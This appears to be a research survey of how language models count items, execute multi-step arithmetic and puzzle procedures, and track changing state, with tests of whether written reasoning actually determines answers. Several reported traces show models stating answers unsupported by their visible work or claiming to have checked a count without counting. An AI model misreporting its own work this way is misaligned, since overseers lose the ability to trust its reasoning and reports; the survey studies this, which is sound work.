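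The spread of the models' answers only partly resembled the spread of human answers. GPT-4V's slope was statistically indistinguishable from 1 for images of people, butterflies and clip-art cards, but it was 0.73 for plain dots. Gemini's answers mostly did not fit a line. This is a weak test, though, because the numbers only ranged from one to ten, and particularly because the researchers had to leave out the small numbers that a model always got right.

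Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, examined three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their internal representations of large numbers varied less from one sentence to the next than those of small numbers, the reverse of the human pattern. The numbers were written in the text, so the models didn't have to count anything, and the result is only weak evidence of how they count.

The models differ most clearly from people in their sudden collapse on the long rows. People who stop counting become less precise as the set grows, whereas these models go from exact answers to round guesses within a few dozen items. Round guesses lack scalar variability, just as exact counts do, so a tester who finds none can't conclude that a model is counting. Error patterns also differ from one model to the next. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models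 made distinct kinds of error on one list-counting task and that, as Venkatesh also found, the right count was often still present inside the network.

### What reasoning adds to the count

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Written steps ought to help, since a person can count a long row by keeping a written tally.

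Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models ran out of tokens before their limit was clear, so the researchers quadrupled their allowance, which raised the median gain to only one item. The researchers also checked token counts to confirm that the "off" setting worked. They excluded eight further models because the provider applied reasoning anyway.

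The traces help explain why reasoning achieved so little. Dai and Fan examined all 697 traces that led to wrong answers and 305 that led to right answers near or above capacity, using a language model to sort them under fixed rules. In 434 of the 697, the final number cannot be derived from the visible work. In these traces, the model being tested described a method without carrying it out, broke off, gave an answer that contradicted its working, or named a number at the start and then confirmed it.

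Models could also give the right answer without completing a count. Of 80 right answers above capacity, 30 came with no item-by-item count. One model with a capacity of 132 was given a row of 198 items. It stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", which was correct but did not come from the tally. Another model was given 37 items, well within its capacity, and answered 36. It claimed to have checked its count several times but showed no counting.

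The 697 failed traces divide as follows.

| What happened in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model confirmed a number it had already named, or described counting without doing any | 104 |
| The model counted a copy of the row that it was writing itself, and the copy didn't match the prompt | 247 |
| The model counted but got the last group wrong, or put an unmeasured number into a correct formula | 151 |
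| The model kept rechecking until its tokens ran out, or never delivered its number | 195 |

In the largest and most misleading group of traces, the model counts the items by writing its own numbered list, "1: a, 2: a, 3: a", and nothing in the prompt indicates where to stop. In 125 of these traces it stopped at a round number, and in 96 it continued past the true end. One list reached 1,000. Every line of such a list is correct and the answer depends on the last line, but the list measures only how long the model kept writing.

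The figure of 434 should be treated with caution because it includes traces that were cut off at the length limit. Some providers also show a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, so the model may have done work that the researchers never saw. But missing text doesn't explain the runaway lists, in which the model wrote out a count in full without actually counting.

### Giving the items names

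A note such as "50 so far" helps only if the model can find item 51. People can keep their place by crossing items off or holding a finger on the page, but a model can't mark its prompt. In a row of identical a's, no item differs from its neighbours, so the model can't tell where the tally stopped. Dai and Fan therefore treat the test as a measure of how large a count a model can carry without writing it down.

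They checked this with tasks in which every line has its own words, so the model can name each entry in its reasoning and find it again. In the simplest task, the model looks up one entry in a table of words and numbers. In the others, it follows a chain of pointers from word to word, applies a list of additions and subtractions to a running total, or tracks a machine that moves between four states.

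Three models did the lookup perfectly with tables of up to 1,000 entries. Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count at 89 identical items, followed chains of about 300 pointers and applied 320 updates to a running total without an error. GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost count at 115 items, was right 97% of the time on the four-state machine with up to 320 moves. These models can carry out long sequences of written steps.

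The third model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, fits the explanation less well. It counted 352 identical items but failed beyond 276 updates on one of the other tasks, so it got no further when it had distinct words to help it keep its place.

In a copying task, Claude Sonnet 5 could reproduce a row of up to 448 a's exactly, five times its counting capacity of 89. It could evidently keep its place far beyond 89 while writing out a row, so losing its place can't be the whole reason its count fails there.

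The two versions of the study draw different conclusions from the counting limit. In the first, Dai and Fan compared the limit to that of counting on fingers. They said that a model has a finite set of internal states, and that once these run out, "the illusion of rule following disappears". They took the result as evidence that all models lack open-ended logical generalization. They also reported that counting competes with problem solving for the same limited internal resource.

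In the revised version, Dai and Fan restrict the limit to running values that a model can't tie back to the prompt. When they tested whether tasks compete, they found an effect beyond the controls for only one added task in each of two models. Counting capacity correlates with how long a task a model can complete, but they now say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. The running totals and pointer chains support this narrower reading, since a model with no general ability to follow a rule would have failed at those too.

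### Records in a long text

Reasoning helps when a model can tell the items apart. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records about cities through long essays and asked how many there were. They compared twelve models or pairs of models with and without reasoning. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Averaged over passages of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

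The models listed the records one by one in their reasoning traces. Just before they wrote each entry, parts of the network attended mostly to the next record in the passage. A model that answers without reasoning has to draw on all the records at once.

Listing becomes less reliable as the number of records grows. If the model misses each record with probability γ, and the misses are independent, it gets all N records right with probability (1 − γ)^N. At γ = 2%, that is 90% for 5 records but only 67% for 20. A longer passage makes each record harder to find, and the higher miss rate compounds across records. When it reasoned, Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model from Google, found all 5 records every time in short passages but only 43% of the time in passages of 20,000 tokens. Under the formula, a 43% success rate corresponds to missing about 15% of the records.

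The contrast with the identical a's is large, but the comparison is not controlled, because the studies used different models and one measured capacity while the other measured accuracy. A tester can use identical items to see what a model can do without usable notes, or distinguishable items to get a list that a program can check entry by entry for omissions and double counts.

### Pointing at dots

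Researchers can check position in a similar way with pictures. Jia and colleagues gave nine vision-language models a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model specifies and returns the tagged picture. The tool does not recognise objects, so the model has to find them. Because the researchers knew where every object was, they could label each tag as correct, a duplicate or a "phantom" that touched no object, and see which objects the model had left untagged.

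When the models gave only a number, all nine were exact up to about four dots. However, the largest number of dots they could count with at least 80% accuracy ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could use hidden reasoning before answering, and most did. Photographs were much harder, and with 61 to 80 objects even the strongest models were exact only about 20% of the time.

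The tags rarely helped. On photographs with few objects, one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, showed a statistically clear improvement, from 66% to 79%. On the dots, tags lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 48% to 18%. Tags don't help models that place them inaccurately, and GPT-5 mini's correct tags typically landed about 4% of the picture's width away from the object, compared with less than 0.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

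The tags were, however, a good record of how the model counted when the model could point precisely. In crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left out 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about 4 twice, so its errors were mostly skips. The researchers also tested whether the answer depended on the tags by secretly removing a correct one after the first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again 84% of the time, and its final answer matched the number of tags on the picture just as often. If it had fixed on a total in advance and drawn tags to match, it would not have needed to find the missing object. GPT-5 mini replaced the tag only a third of the time, and even in ordinary runs its stated total often differed from its number of tags.

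Pointing also lets researchers reverse the order of a count, which should not change the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same total in both directions on 86% of pictures, about as often as when it counted twice in the same direction. Flash-Lite gave the same total on 65% of pictures when it repeated a direction, but on only 44% when it reversed. Some of that gap arose because the reverse scan was harder, but part of it remained when the researchers rotated the picture instead.

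### Checking that every item counts equally

A model that numbers items to reach a total should be able to identify which item got which number. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short lists without letting them reason first. Qwen3.5-9B gave the length of lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. With 20 letters, it could name the letter at a given position 84% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16% of the time when it was counted from the end. Someone who had just counted to 20 would know that the second letter from the end was number 19. The result suggests that the model reached the total without numbering the letters, although it might have numbered them and been unable to look up the numbers afterwards.

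A more direct test measures how much each item contributes to the answer. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models one letter at a time, each in a separate message, and asked which of two target letters, A or B, had appeared more often. The exact method is to keep a running difference, adding 1 for every A and subtracting 1 for every B, which gives each one the same weight wherever it comes in the sequence.

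Take the sequence A, B, A, A, B. The running difference ends at +1, so A wins. If the last letter counted four times as much as the others, the sum would be 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and the answer would be B. From a single wrong answer a tester couldn't tell why the model went wrong, but hundreds of random sequences reveal the weights. The researchers wrote x₁ to x_T for the letters in a sequence (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for anything else) and y for the strength of the model's final preference for A, and fitted

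y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error.

The fitted weights w₁ to w_T form what psychologists call an integration kernel. For an exact count the kernel is flat.

Seven models, none using more than 12 billion parameters per token, saw sequences of 20 to 60 letters. When they answered at once, they did about as well as an uninformed guess, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest. When the same models reasoned after the last letter, all the letters had nearly equal influence and the answers improved. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and counted them again. The amount of reasoning also depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were, as expected if the models recount every letter.

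A flat kernel is necessary for an exact count but not sufficient. A model that looked at only ten randomly chosen letters each time would also have equal weights on average, but it would often be wrong. The tester therefore has to check both the kernel and the exact score. The format's use of separate messages may also partly explain the uneven kernel, and larger models may not show this unevenness.

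Feedback did not help the models count without reasoning. Xue and colleagues had them play ten such games in a row and told them after each one whether they were right. Over the ten games, the models became more confident but less accurate, and the last letter influenced their answers even more.

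## Arithmetic procedures: checking each written step

An arithmetic procedure lets a program check a value on every line, whereas a row of identical items leaves little to check except the total. The tester gives the model two numbers and a list of instructions, each naming the earlier values it uses. A short program runs the same list, saves every result, and compares the results with the model's trace line by line.

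### A five-step example

In this invented example, the inputs are S1 = 9 and S2 = 4, and the fourth column shows the values a model writes.

| Line | Instruction | Correct value | Model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 | 13 | Right |
| 2 | S4 = S3 × S2 | 52 | 42 | First wrong step |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S3 | 39 | 29 | Wrong value, but it follows from the model's own 42 |
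| 4 | S6 = S5 + S4 | 91 | nothing | Skipped |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S3 | 78 | 58 | Wrong value, with no written S6 to check it against |
| Answer | Return S7 | 78 | 68 | Doesn't follow from line 5 |

The program can compare a line with the correct value, or it can redo the line's calculation using the numbers the model wrote earlier. Line 3 fails the first check only because of the error in line 2. It passes the second because 42 − 13 is 29, so the model made no new mistake there.

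The missing line 4 is less clear-cut. From the model's own numbers, S6 should be 29 + 42 = 71, and 71 − 13 gives the 58 on line 5. The model probably calculated 71 without writing it down, so a missing line does not always mean a skipped step. The final 68 could be a copying error or could have come from somewhere other than the trace.

The same check works on puzzles if the program tests whether each move is legal. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a trace from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The solver has to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The first 22 moves are correct. On move 23 the model puts disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal, and it then makes about 40 more invalid moves. At move 63 its output states that all the disks have arrived, though the puzzle takes at least 127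 moves.

### Fifteen models and up to 95 steps

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure has 5 to 95 steps and starts with S1 = x, S2 = y and S3 = S1 + S2. Every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two values drawn from S2 and the k most recent results, where k is a look-back setting from 1 to 7.

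The prompt told the models to show their steps and put the final number between a pair of tags. The researchers then measured six things.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | Share of items on which the first tagged answer equals the correct one, with both rounded to three decimals | A right number outside the tags |
| Correct@Any | Share of items on which any tagged answer is correct | Corrections made before the first tag |
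| Parseable answer rate | Share of outputs with at least one tagged answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Answer position | Location of the first tagged answer, as a percentage of the output's length | Whether any steps came before it |
| Step-following behavior | Number of "Step k" markers in the trace, compared with the number of steps required | Whether the model computed anything at those markers |
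| Correct prefix | Share of steps before the first wrong one, where a step is right if it follows from the model's own earlier values to within 0.1% | Steps the model didn't write |

Average first-answer accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Part of the fall came from missing answers, since the share of responses with a parseable answer fell by about 25 percentage points over the same range. On longer procedures, the traces also contained fewer step markers than there were steps to execute.

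The number of step markers in an output is a rough guide to how many steps the model computed. Some models restated the instructions as "Step 1, Step 2" but computed only a few of the steps. Of the outputs with exactly the right number of markers, only 36.9% had every step right.

The correct prefix is much more informative. The researchers report it for the ten models that showed intermediate values in at least half of their outputs. It fell from 88.8% of the steps in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones, and most models made their first error in the first 10 to 40% of the procedure. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but bookkeeping errors, such as using the wrong earlier value, swapping the two values or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as procedures got longer. Among these ten models, a longer look-back also lowered accuracy on procedures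 with mixed operations, from 32.4% at k = 1 to 22.1% at k = 7.

Models almost never followed a wrong tagged answer with a right one. On average, Correct@Any exceeded first-answer accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. Correct@Any doesn't count corrections inside the working, so models may still correct themselves there. Taking the last value a model wrote for each step instead of the first raised the share of steps matching the correct values before the first mismatch from 43% to 54% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The same change lowered it from 47% to 42% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so that model's revisions made its working less accurate overall.

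Early answers are also easy to misread. Qwen3-4B often answered near the start of its output, but it had usually written all the steps first, within one or two hundred tokens, and then kept writing at length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered before showing any steps. It wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs, yet had the highest accuracy of any model, at 60%. It normally writes its reasoning in a separate channel, so the scored text may not include all of its work.

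### How much the test design matters

The 63% and 20% are averages over very different models. Mistral-7B got only 1.5% right overall and Olmo-3-7B 2.0%, so their accuracy could not fall much as the procedures got longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 56.6% over the whole benchmark, but got 96.8% right across all lengths on two of the easier sets, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a look-back of 1. The study included no commercial frontier models.

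Olmo's score probably reflects the answer format more than its arithmetic. The prompt has an instruction to show the intermediate steps, followed by one to output only the tagged answer. Its format example uses the number 42, and on one problem whose answer is 8, Olmo output only 42 in tags. Olmo rarely showed its steps, and even when it showed them and they were all correct, its first tagged answer was correct only 1.4% of the time.

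Large numbers explain some of the decline. Repeated multiplication produces results as large as 10^190, and few models will match those to the last digit. But accuracy also fell when every value stayed below 100, from 59.6% at 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% at 85 to 95 steps. The results also depend on the checker's tolerance. If it accepts steps within 1% instead of 0.1%, the correct prefix of Magistral-Small rises from 51.7% to 85.1%, so many of the steps it had counted as errors were small approximations.

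The researchers deliberately kept procedures that produce infinite or undefined values, and leaving these out changes no model's accuracy by more than 0.5 points. Division by zero may cause a further problem, because the program that produced the answer key skips any step that raises an error, as division by zero does in ordinary Python. The key would then contain the last value computed before the failure, and a filter for infinite values wouldn't catch it.

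Output limits matter less because models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the researchers reran any model that hit that limit without answering, using the longest context it supported.

A more serious weakness is that many of the long procedures have short solutions. With a look-back of 1, each step uses only S2 and the previous result. If every operation is addition, the procedure adds y at each step, so the result after n steps is x + ny. For x = 3 and y = 8, the answer after 95 steps is 3 + 95 × 8 = 763, which takes one multiplication and one addition.

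Mixed operations can also cancel. The study's sample procedure adds y to x, subtracts y twice and then adds it back, so the answer is x. The procedure has another step whose result nothing else uses, and a model can get such a step wrong and still reach the right answer. These steps are common at longer look-backs. With a look-back of k, each of the next k steps uses two values picked from the k + 1 available, so the chance that none of them uses a particular result is (1 − 2/(k + 1))^k. This is between 11% and 13% for look-backs from 2 to 7.

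A tester can avoid this by having the generating program trace back from the final value and keep only procedures in which every step affects that value. Checking for cancellation is harder, but the program can at least change each intermediate value in turn and confirm that the final answer changes.

### Why long procedures fail

In the simplest account, errors compound over the steps of a procedure just as they do over a list of records. If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability

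accuracy = p^n.

If each step has the same independent chance p of being correct, an accuracy of 63% at 5 steps gives p = 0.63^(1/5), or about 0.91. A 95-step procedure is like nineteen 5-step procedures in a row, so its predicted accuracy is 0.63^19, or about 0.02%. Panda and colleagues found 20%, about a thousand times the prediction.

Averaging over models with different values of p could explain all of this gap. Suppose half the models have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.80. At 5 steps they score 95% and 33%, which averages to 64%. At 95 steps they score 38% and practically zero, which averages to 19%. The average departs from the formula even though each model follows it exactly, because by 95 steps almost all the correct answers come from the models with p = 0.99.

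Failures unrelated to the number of steps would have a similar effect. If formatting errors ruin a third of a model's answers at every length, then accuracy is 0.67 × p^n, and p = 0.987 fits both the 63% and the 20%. This is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two results. A tester would have to fit each model's results separately across all ten lengths to tell these explanations apart.

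Shortcuts are a third possibility, since the length of a procedure hardly matters to a model that computes x + ny.

The correct prefix is a better test of the formula because it doesn't depend on the final answer. With a constant p, its expected value is (p + p² + … + p^n)/n. The 88.8% at 5 steps gives p = 0.96, which predicts about 25% at 95 steps. The measured value was 28.4%, so the formula fits the written steps much better than it fits the answers. The measured values are averages over ten models, though, and the close match may be partly luck. At p = 0.96, only about 2% of 95-step traces would be free of errors, which suggests that many right answers on long procedures came with a flawed trace. In seven of the ten models, between 12% and 20% of all items did have a right answer and at least one wrong step.

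Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish. The length at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, a model completes a 69-step task correctly about half the time. Raising p by less than one percentage point, to 0.999, lets it complete a task ten times as long, 693 steps, at the same success rate.

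Researchers tested whether a model's accuracy on each turn stays constant over a long task. Models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many words, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running sum. When they answered without reasoning, nearly all of them got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more mistakes the models made next, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

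This effect makes accuracy fall faster than p^n, so it can't explain why Panda and colleagues found a slower fall.

With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sinha and colleagues note that a running sum can in principle be computed in parallel, so these figures don't show that a model went through thousands of steps in order.

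*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests gpt-oss-120b on MD5, a procedure with no known shortcut. MD5 scrambles a text into a 128-bit code by updating four numbers over 64 rounds, and its designers intended that nobody could predict the code without doing the work. The model ran MD5 through 196 calls to small tools, which did the arithmetic, but it had to pass the right numbers from each call to the next. If it handled each call correctly with probability p = 0.99, 14% of runs would succeed. With the better of two providers hosting the model, 21 of 105 runs (20%) got the code exactly right, 13 produced a wrong code, and 71 never produced one. The implied p is 0.992 if the unfinished runs count as failures and 0.998 if they are excluded.

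They compared each call with the correct sequence and found the first one with a wrong input. They put that mistake into a correct run of MD5 to see what code it would produce. If the result matches the model's wrong code, that one mistake explains the whole failure. Some errors also recurred in the same place. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded. A constant chance of error per step wouldn't produce that pattern.

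### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple started a public argument about such failures with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave models puzzles that can be made larger, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary models on small puzzles and did better on medium ones, but both kinds of model solved none of the large ones. The researchers saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

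*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply drafted mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the test mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves, more than a model may be able to write out. The scoring also counted models as failing on puzzles that had no solution. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a long solution can consist of very easy moves.

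The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, and a tester should always run a solver first. The objection about length is right for the largest puzzles but doesn't explain why models start failing on much shorter ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that success collapsed after five or six disks, and seven disks take only 127 moves. Sinha and colleagues give a better explanation. The models knew the method, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then made mistakes while carrying it out. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would complete 127 moves 28% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never.

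The million-step study solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It made a separate model call for each move and used voting to remove errors. This counters the claim that language models can't get through such a puzzle at all, but it isn't evidence that a model can do so in one trace, because the surrounding software kept track of the moves.

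Voting works on the Tower of Hanoi because errors there are rare on every move. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But in Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves on the larger puzzles wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on those moves, because the majority is usually wrong. The hard moves differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be a property of the puzzle.

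Pushkin and Abbé got the model through many of the hard moves by having it plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. Using this method, and given the solution strategy in its prompt, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 pieces on each side in 80% of runs. A few moves caused most of the failures, which a single p for the whole task would not have shown.

### Wrong answers that reveal a faulty method

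Long before language models, education researchers used wrong answers to work out how children calculate. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted to explain students' mistakes as well as detect them. Their system, BUGGY, represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures. A program could then predict a student's wrong answers by replacing one of these procedures with a faulty version, or "bug".

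The correct answer to 523 − 167 is 356. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 7 − 3 = 4, 6 − 2 = 4 and 5 − 1 = 4, and answers 444. A child who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column gets 13 − 7 = 6, 12 − 6 = 6 and 5 − 1 = 4, and answers 466. Each wrong answer points to a particular mistake, and that information is lost if the answer is only marked wrong.

Whether the tester can tell the two bugs apart depends on the problem. On 587 − 143, no column needs borrowing, so both children get the right answer. On 62 − 17, both get 55 instead of 45. A program can avoid such problems by running every known bug on each candidate and keeping only the problems on which the answers differ.

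Brown and Van Lehn report that BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, analyzed the work of thousands of students and produced a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, note that such programs failed to diagnose about half of the children they analyzed. Many wrong answers are careless slips or come from a child who changes method from one problem to the next.

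Work on language models' own bugs is more piecemeal. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found one that occurs when the first number is smaller than the second. The models often gave the right digits without the minus sign, so 167 − 523 would become 356. Readouts of the models' activations could still show whether the result should be negative. In a version of the MD5 test where a language model also did the arithmetic, Pai and Xian found that it would add large numbers correctly and then subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32. Gemini's counts that were exactly 100 short are another example. In each case, the size of the error is better evidence of its cause than the error rate is.

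Panda and colleagues applied the same idea to single steps. When a value was wrong, their program tried the instruction with the numbers swapped, with a different operation and with other earlier values. If one of these changes gave the number the model wrote, the program recorded that change as the type of error. With many earlier values to try, some matches will be coincidences.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 documented bugs in students' procedures into programs and used them to test whether models can predict a student's mistakes. Nine models solved 66% of the problems themselves. Given one wrong answer from a student, they correctly predicted the same student's answer to a differently worded problem only 40% of the time.

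Another of their tests is closer to a probe task. The researchers described the faulty rule outright, such as √(a² + b²) = a + b, and told the model to apply it. Three large models produced the expected wrong answer 47.5% of the time, though they solved 68.5% of ordinary problems. A faulty rule makes a useful test because a model that falls back on the familiar method will give the true answer instead of the expected wrong one. A low score may also result from an unclear description, so the tester should check the model's steps as well.

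### When every line is right

A trace can pass every check even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer. In one output that Panda and colleagues print, Mistral-7B first gives 12 as its tagged answer. It then works through all five steps correctly, arrives at 8, and repeats that the final result is 12. The first 12 can't have come from the steps, because the model hadn't written them yet.

Wrong answers after correct steps were fairly common. When every visible step was right, Qwen3-4B's first answer was right 84% of the time, while the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got its first answer right only 35% of the time. Some of these failures came from rounding or missing tags, so not all of them show that the model ignored its steps.

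Agreement between the steps and the answer is harder to interpret. In the 95-step addition with x = 3 and y = 8, a model could write 95 correct lines, each 8 more than the last, but get the final 763 by calculating 3 + 95 × 8 internally. The program would mark every line and the answer correct whether or not the model used line 95 to get the answer.

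## Tracking a changing state: altering the steps to see whether the answer follows

A tester can change line 95 to find out whether the model used it. If the tester replaces 763 with 755 and the model answers 755, the answer came from that line. If the model still answers 763, it got the number some other way, perhaps by using the previous line, applying a formula internally, or going back to the question. An unchanged answer is therefore usually harder to interpret than a changed one.

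### Ways to alter a trace

This kind of test goes back to Lanham and colleagues, who altered traces in four ways: cutting them short, inserting mistakes, having a language model reword them without seeing the question, and replacing them entirely with rows of dots.

Dots give the network more tokens to process but contain no reasoning. They didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, so extra processing alone did not explain why traces help. Rewording the traces made almost no difference, which is evidence against hidden information in the wording.

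The effect of a planted mistake is easier to see when the model can answer with any number. One multiple-choice question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model went on to calculate 6%. But 6% was not among the five choices, so the model picked 4.67%. If it could have given any number, the tester would have seen the 6% that the mistake predicts. A language model also wrote the planted mistakes, and the researchers judged at least 80% of them plausible, whereas on a probe task a program can plant a definite error every time.

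Later researchers added a swap, in which the model receives reasoning written for a different case. Each alteration leaves more than one explanation open.

| Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of it | The model needed the text, or the extra passes that came with it | The model can answer without the text, though it may have used it when it was there |
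| Cut it short | The missing steps still had work to do | The earlier steps were enough, or the model finished the work in one pass |
| Insert an error | The model relied on the altered step, or the edit confused it | The model ignored the step, corrected it, or got the value from another line or from the question |
| Reword it | The wording mattered, or the new version lost a detail | The wording carried nothing that the answer needed |
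| Replace it with filler | The content mattered, or the unusual text disrupted the model | The model didn't need the content, though it may have used the extra passes |
| Swap in reasoning for another case | The model followed the new reasoning, if it gives the other case's answer; otherwise it may be confused | The answer came from the question, or both cases have the same answer |

### Files with changing locks

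Tracking tasks suit the swap especially well because two cases can differ in a single fact. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) used a language model as an agent that issued commands to a computer and read the results. The computer held three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The model had to move every unlocked log to an archive, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report was locked at the end. It had eight turns, with one command per turn.

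The opening message lists whether each file is locked. After the model's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The next message names the file but not its new state. If beta.log starts locked, one flip unlocks it and the model may move it. A second flip locks it again, and moving it then breaks the rule. The full history stays in the prompt, so the model always has the information it needs, and a short program can replay it to find every lock's true state.

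In principle, a model could track a lock's state without writing anything. The state depends only on its last known value and whether the number of flips since then is odd or even, and a circuit of fixed depth can count the flips. The theorem on erased traces therefore doesn't apply, and only measurement can show whether a particular model needs its written steps.

The measure is the violation rate:

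violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file ÷ all such attempts on files still waiting to be archived.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts (130 of 570) when it wrote only commands, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. The newer Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 15.2% of attempts without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. Reasoning also raised the share of episodes that Qwen3-8B completed correctly, from 44% to about 75%, which suggests that the model didn't lower its rate simply by hardly moving anything.

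### Fresh reasoning and old notes

Reasoning could have helped by letting the model work out the locks before acting, and by leaving notes in the prompt for later turns. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi ran the reasoning model in three setups. One kept all earlier reasoning in the prompt, another kept only the short reply that followed it, and the last kept only the commands.

All three had low violation rates, so the model didn't need its old reasoning as long as it reasoned again. For Qwen3-8B, writing new reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping old reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

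Old notes did help a model that wasn't reasoning at the time. The researchers took 400 saved decisions and asked for the next command without fresh reasoning. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 5.25% of decisions when the prompt contained only the earlier commands, and in 1.25% when it also contained the model's earlier reasoning and replies. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 9.75% to 1.25%, partly because it moved fewer files. In episodes of sixteen turns and seven flips, where Qwen3-8B reasoned on every turn, keeping the old reasoning also cut its violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

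A model's notes can mislead it once the state changes. The researchers found 75 points where Qwen3-8B had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then added a message announcing a flip that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model still moved the file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with 10 when its notes were removed.

Fresh reasoning made the model much more responsive to the flip, but it still moved the locked file in 21 cases. In all 21, the file had also flipped earlier in the episode, which suggests the model mixed up the announcements. In a new run of the test, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence.

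### Replacing the reasoning

To test why the reasoning helped, the researchers took 400 saved histories and changed only the text just before the command. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 6% of its attempts with its own reasoning and in 49% with none. The rate was 47% when an equal number of dots replaced the reasoning, and 82% when the model was given reasoning it had written for another episode, though the last figure comes from only 28 attempts. The benefit therefore came from the reasoning's content about that particular history, not from the extra tokens or the presence of fluent text about locked files.

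A correct table of every file's lock and location lowered the rate of rule-breaking per attempt to 32%, but the model moved files more often and checked them less, so it broke the rule more times in total (32 instead of 21). It often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning must therefore have done more than recover the locks, and it probably also connected them to the rule about which files the model could move.

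Swapping the reasoning between histories is the most informative test. The researchers made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was locked at the start, and its lock status never changed afterwards. They had Qwen3-8B reason about each version separately and then exchanged the reasoning. With its own reasoning, the model moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. When it was given a locked history with the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43. With the reasoning held constant, changing the history affected the decision in at most two pairs, so the model was acting on the reasoning even though it could also read the history.

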